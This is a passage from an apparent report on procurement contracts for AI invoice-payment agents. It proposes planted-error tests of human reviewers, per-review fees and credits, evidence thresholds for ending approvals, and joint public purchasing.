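The auditor should put these requests directly into the approval queue. If the auditor emails a false invoice to the agent instead, the agent may reject it before the reviewer sees it. The software must also block payment on these requests, so that no real money goes out if the reviewer approves one.

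Suppose a buyer plants 50 errors a quarter and requires reviewers to catch at least 40. A reviewer who truly catches 60 percent of errors would catch 30 on average. If each planted error gives the reviewer the same independent 60 percent chance, the probability of passing is

sum over k from 40 to 50 of C(50, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(50 − k) ≈ 0.0022

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 errors the reviewer catches. The reviewer would pass in about one of every 455 quarters, or less than once a century.

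| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of catching at least 40 of 50 | Chance of catching at least 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 70% | 8% | 38% |
| 80% | 58% | 68% |
| 90% | 99% | 93% |

Reviewers whose true catch rate is near the pass mark will often fail the test. Someone who catches 80 percent of errors on average would fail in about 42 percent of quarters, so a team needs to catch nearly 90 percent to pass reliably. People in the experiments described earlier caught about 40 to 60 percent of ordinary errors. The planted errors may also be unrealistically subtle, so a buyer should run the test for a quarter or two before tying payment to the result.

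A small company that plants only ten errors a quarter learns much less. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors on average would still catch at least eight of the ten in about one of every six quarters. Judging the reviewer on a full year's 40 errors, with a pass mark of 32, cuts the chance that this reviewer passes to below 1 percent.

Reviewers could also pass by refusing everything, so the contract must also limit how many genuine payments they refuse. In Yan's experiment, people who checked every action blocked about 6 percent of the actions the task required. At that rate, a team handling 1,500 genuine requests a quarter would hold up nearly 90 of them, and suppliers would complain.

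A more serious problem is that reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, for example if the false invoices always arrive on a Monday or share a layout. Suppose a reviewer recognises and rejects half of the 50 planted errors, but still catches only 60 percent of the rest. The chance of passing rises from 0.2 percent to 59 percent, although the reviewer is no better at stopping real fraud.

To make tests harder to recognise, the auditor can copy real fraud attempts, vary the timing and have several people write the invoices. If reviewers do much better on old test designs than on new ones, they have probably learned to recognise the old ones. Checks after payment can also reveal real errors that reviewers approved.

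With frequent tests and the improved agent, nearly 95 percent of the errors reviewers see among the riskiest payments would be planted, and about three requests a quarter would be truly harmful. This could keep reviewers alert, because errors would no longer be so rare. But they might also start to assume that every suspicious invoice is a test, and so refuse a real one without warning the supplier that a thief has taken over its email account.

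Other fields already plant errors. Airport X-ray machines add images of weapons to pictures of real bags, and many employers send their staff fake phishing emails. Anthropic also slipped a dangerous command into paid testers' permission requests. Neither the EU clauses nor the Finnish taxonomy mentions planted errors, so using them in contracts for AI agents is only this report's proposal. They would fit well in the taxonomy's scenario tests with typical users.

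### Paying for approvals and penalising failure

Under the European Commission's clauses, the vendor gets no extra fee for meeting the requirements unless the parties agree otherwise. This keeps the bill simple, but a vendor whose own staff do the reviewing earns more by reviewing less. The buyer could instead pay separately for each review, for example $2 per decision. The fee should be the same whether the reviewer approves or refuses.

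A separate price also makes approvals easier to cut. Translation clients, for example, can see what revision costs, and many decline it. A buyer that lists approvals separately should therefore require a formal amendment to drop them.

The contract could also include a credit, an automatic discount when the vendor's reviewers fail the planted-error test. Suppose the vendor's reviewers handle 1,500 decisions a quarter and spend two minutes on each, which costs $2,250 in staff time. Cutting that to 40 seconds each would save the vendor $1,500. If the rushed reviewers caught only 60 percent of errors, they would almost certainly fail the test, and a $2,000 credit would take back more than the savings. A careful team that caught 90 percent would occasionally fail by chance, which would cost the vendor about $20 a quarter on average.

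The EU clauses contain no such credits. If an audit finds a failure, the vendor must fix it by a deadline and loses its fee for helping with the audit. Missing the deadline puts the vendor in default, but a buyer that depends on the system may not want to act on the default. A modest credit is easier to enforce because the buyer doesn't have to threaten to end the contract. Cloud companies already offer credits for downtime, but a credit for inattentive reviewers would be new.

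Credits don't help when the buyer's own employees review the requests. In that case, the results should go to someone who can add staff or reduce the number of requests. Punishing an overworked reviewer would probably lead to more refusals.

### When evidence permits fewer approvals

The contract should state in advance when the buyer may stop reviewing a type of payment. Without such a rule, managers can describe any cut in review as a response to the agent's good record.

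In the cost model, full review stopped being worthwhile for the buyer when fewer than about one action in 3,000 was harmful. If the true rate were one in 3,000, a run of 9,000 payments with no harmful ones would happen only about 5 percent of the time. The contract could therefore require 9,000 harmless payments in a row before review ends. This assumes the company eventually discovers every harmful payment. If it discovers only 60 percent of them, the contract would need to require 15,000 payments in a row with no harm discovered.

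The threshold should be stricter if mistakes also hurt outsiders. In the model, each harmful action then adds $45,000 in outside losses, so review is worthwhile until fewer than one action in 30,000 is harmful, and the run grows from 9,000 to 90,000 actions.

A model update would restart the count, because the record covers only the old model. At 500 payments a month, a run of 9,000 takes 18 months, and vendors often release new models faster than that. Approvals for rare, risky payments might therefore never end. That seems acceptable for changed bank details, where review costs little compared with the possible loss. Routine payments are far more numerous, so a buyer could reach the target for them within weeks. A single harmful payment should bring the approvals back.

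Numerical rules like this are only proposals. Each buyer would have to choose its own threshold and decide who checks the evidence. The person checking should not be the manager whose team saves the time.

### Small buyers and joint purchasing

A small company that buys an invoice agent by subscription probably won't get any of these terms by asking. The vendor sells the same product to thousands of customers and may refuse to keep an old model running for one of them. Without any change to the vendor's contract, a small buyer can still choose a product with suitable settings, restrict who may change them and plant its own test errors.

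An article in the National Law Review suggests that a vendor's refusal to cover losses from inaccurate output can lead to a discussion of human-in-the-loop duties. For example, a vendor that won't cover losses from mistaken payments might agree to provide a working approval step instead.

Public agencies can also buy together. Most of the state AI contracts in the data that Kim and Kesari cite came through NASPO ValuePoint, the joint purchasing programme of the US states' procurement officials. Joint purchasing increases bargaining power, but the average contract in the data lasts seven years, so a state that joins a contract without approval terms could be bound by it through many generations of AI models.

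Kim and Kesari propose that a group of states write shared AI clauses through NASPO within 12 months, starting from IEEE 3119-2025, an international standard for buying AI. The proposed minimum covers bias testing, explanations, data and performance, but not approval before an action, which someone would have to add.

The GovAI Coalition already helps agencies share contracts, and its members had submitted more than 100 joint purchasing contracts by August 2025, according to the GovAI Coalition (2025). Joint demand can also influence what vendors do. Kuehnert and colleagues report that vendors who want to join the coalition or sell to its members now usually start by completing a FactSheet. But completing a form takes a vendor little effort, and no comparable evidence shows that agencies have jointly insisted on an approval step and then checked that people used it.

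### The objection that detailed terms drive vendors away

Vendors may charge more for a contract with many conditions, or decide not to bid. The law firm RDJ asked why a commercial vendor of lower-risk AI would voluntarily accept the strict terms in the EU's 2023 draft. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail, and prefers short, clear contracts. The Pentagon suspended outside security assessments partly because it feared losing suppliers.

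Kim and Kesari expect standard clauses to have the opposite effect. If every state uses the same wording, vendors spend less time negotiating, and small firms without a government sales team can see what they need to do. Neither side provides data on prices or numbers of bidders, so it's hard to say who is right. The answer probably depends on which term the contract includes. Several vendors already sell approval settings and activity logs, so asking for them should cost little. Keeping an old model available for a month could be expensive for a vendor that runs one version for everyone.

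A buyer can reduce the risk by making only a few terms mandatory. Abbasi and colleagues separate mandatory requirements from criteria that earn a bidder extra points. For an invoice agent, the mandatory terms could include the stop before payment, control over settings and the log, while longer notice of updates could earn extra points. Bidders could also price each optional term separately so the buyer could see its cost.

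The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) also recommends a paid trial before full deployment. During the trial, the buyer could count how many requests the agent makes and plant the first errors. Before signing a contract that might last seven years, the buyer would then know roughly how many reviewer hours it needs.
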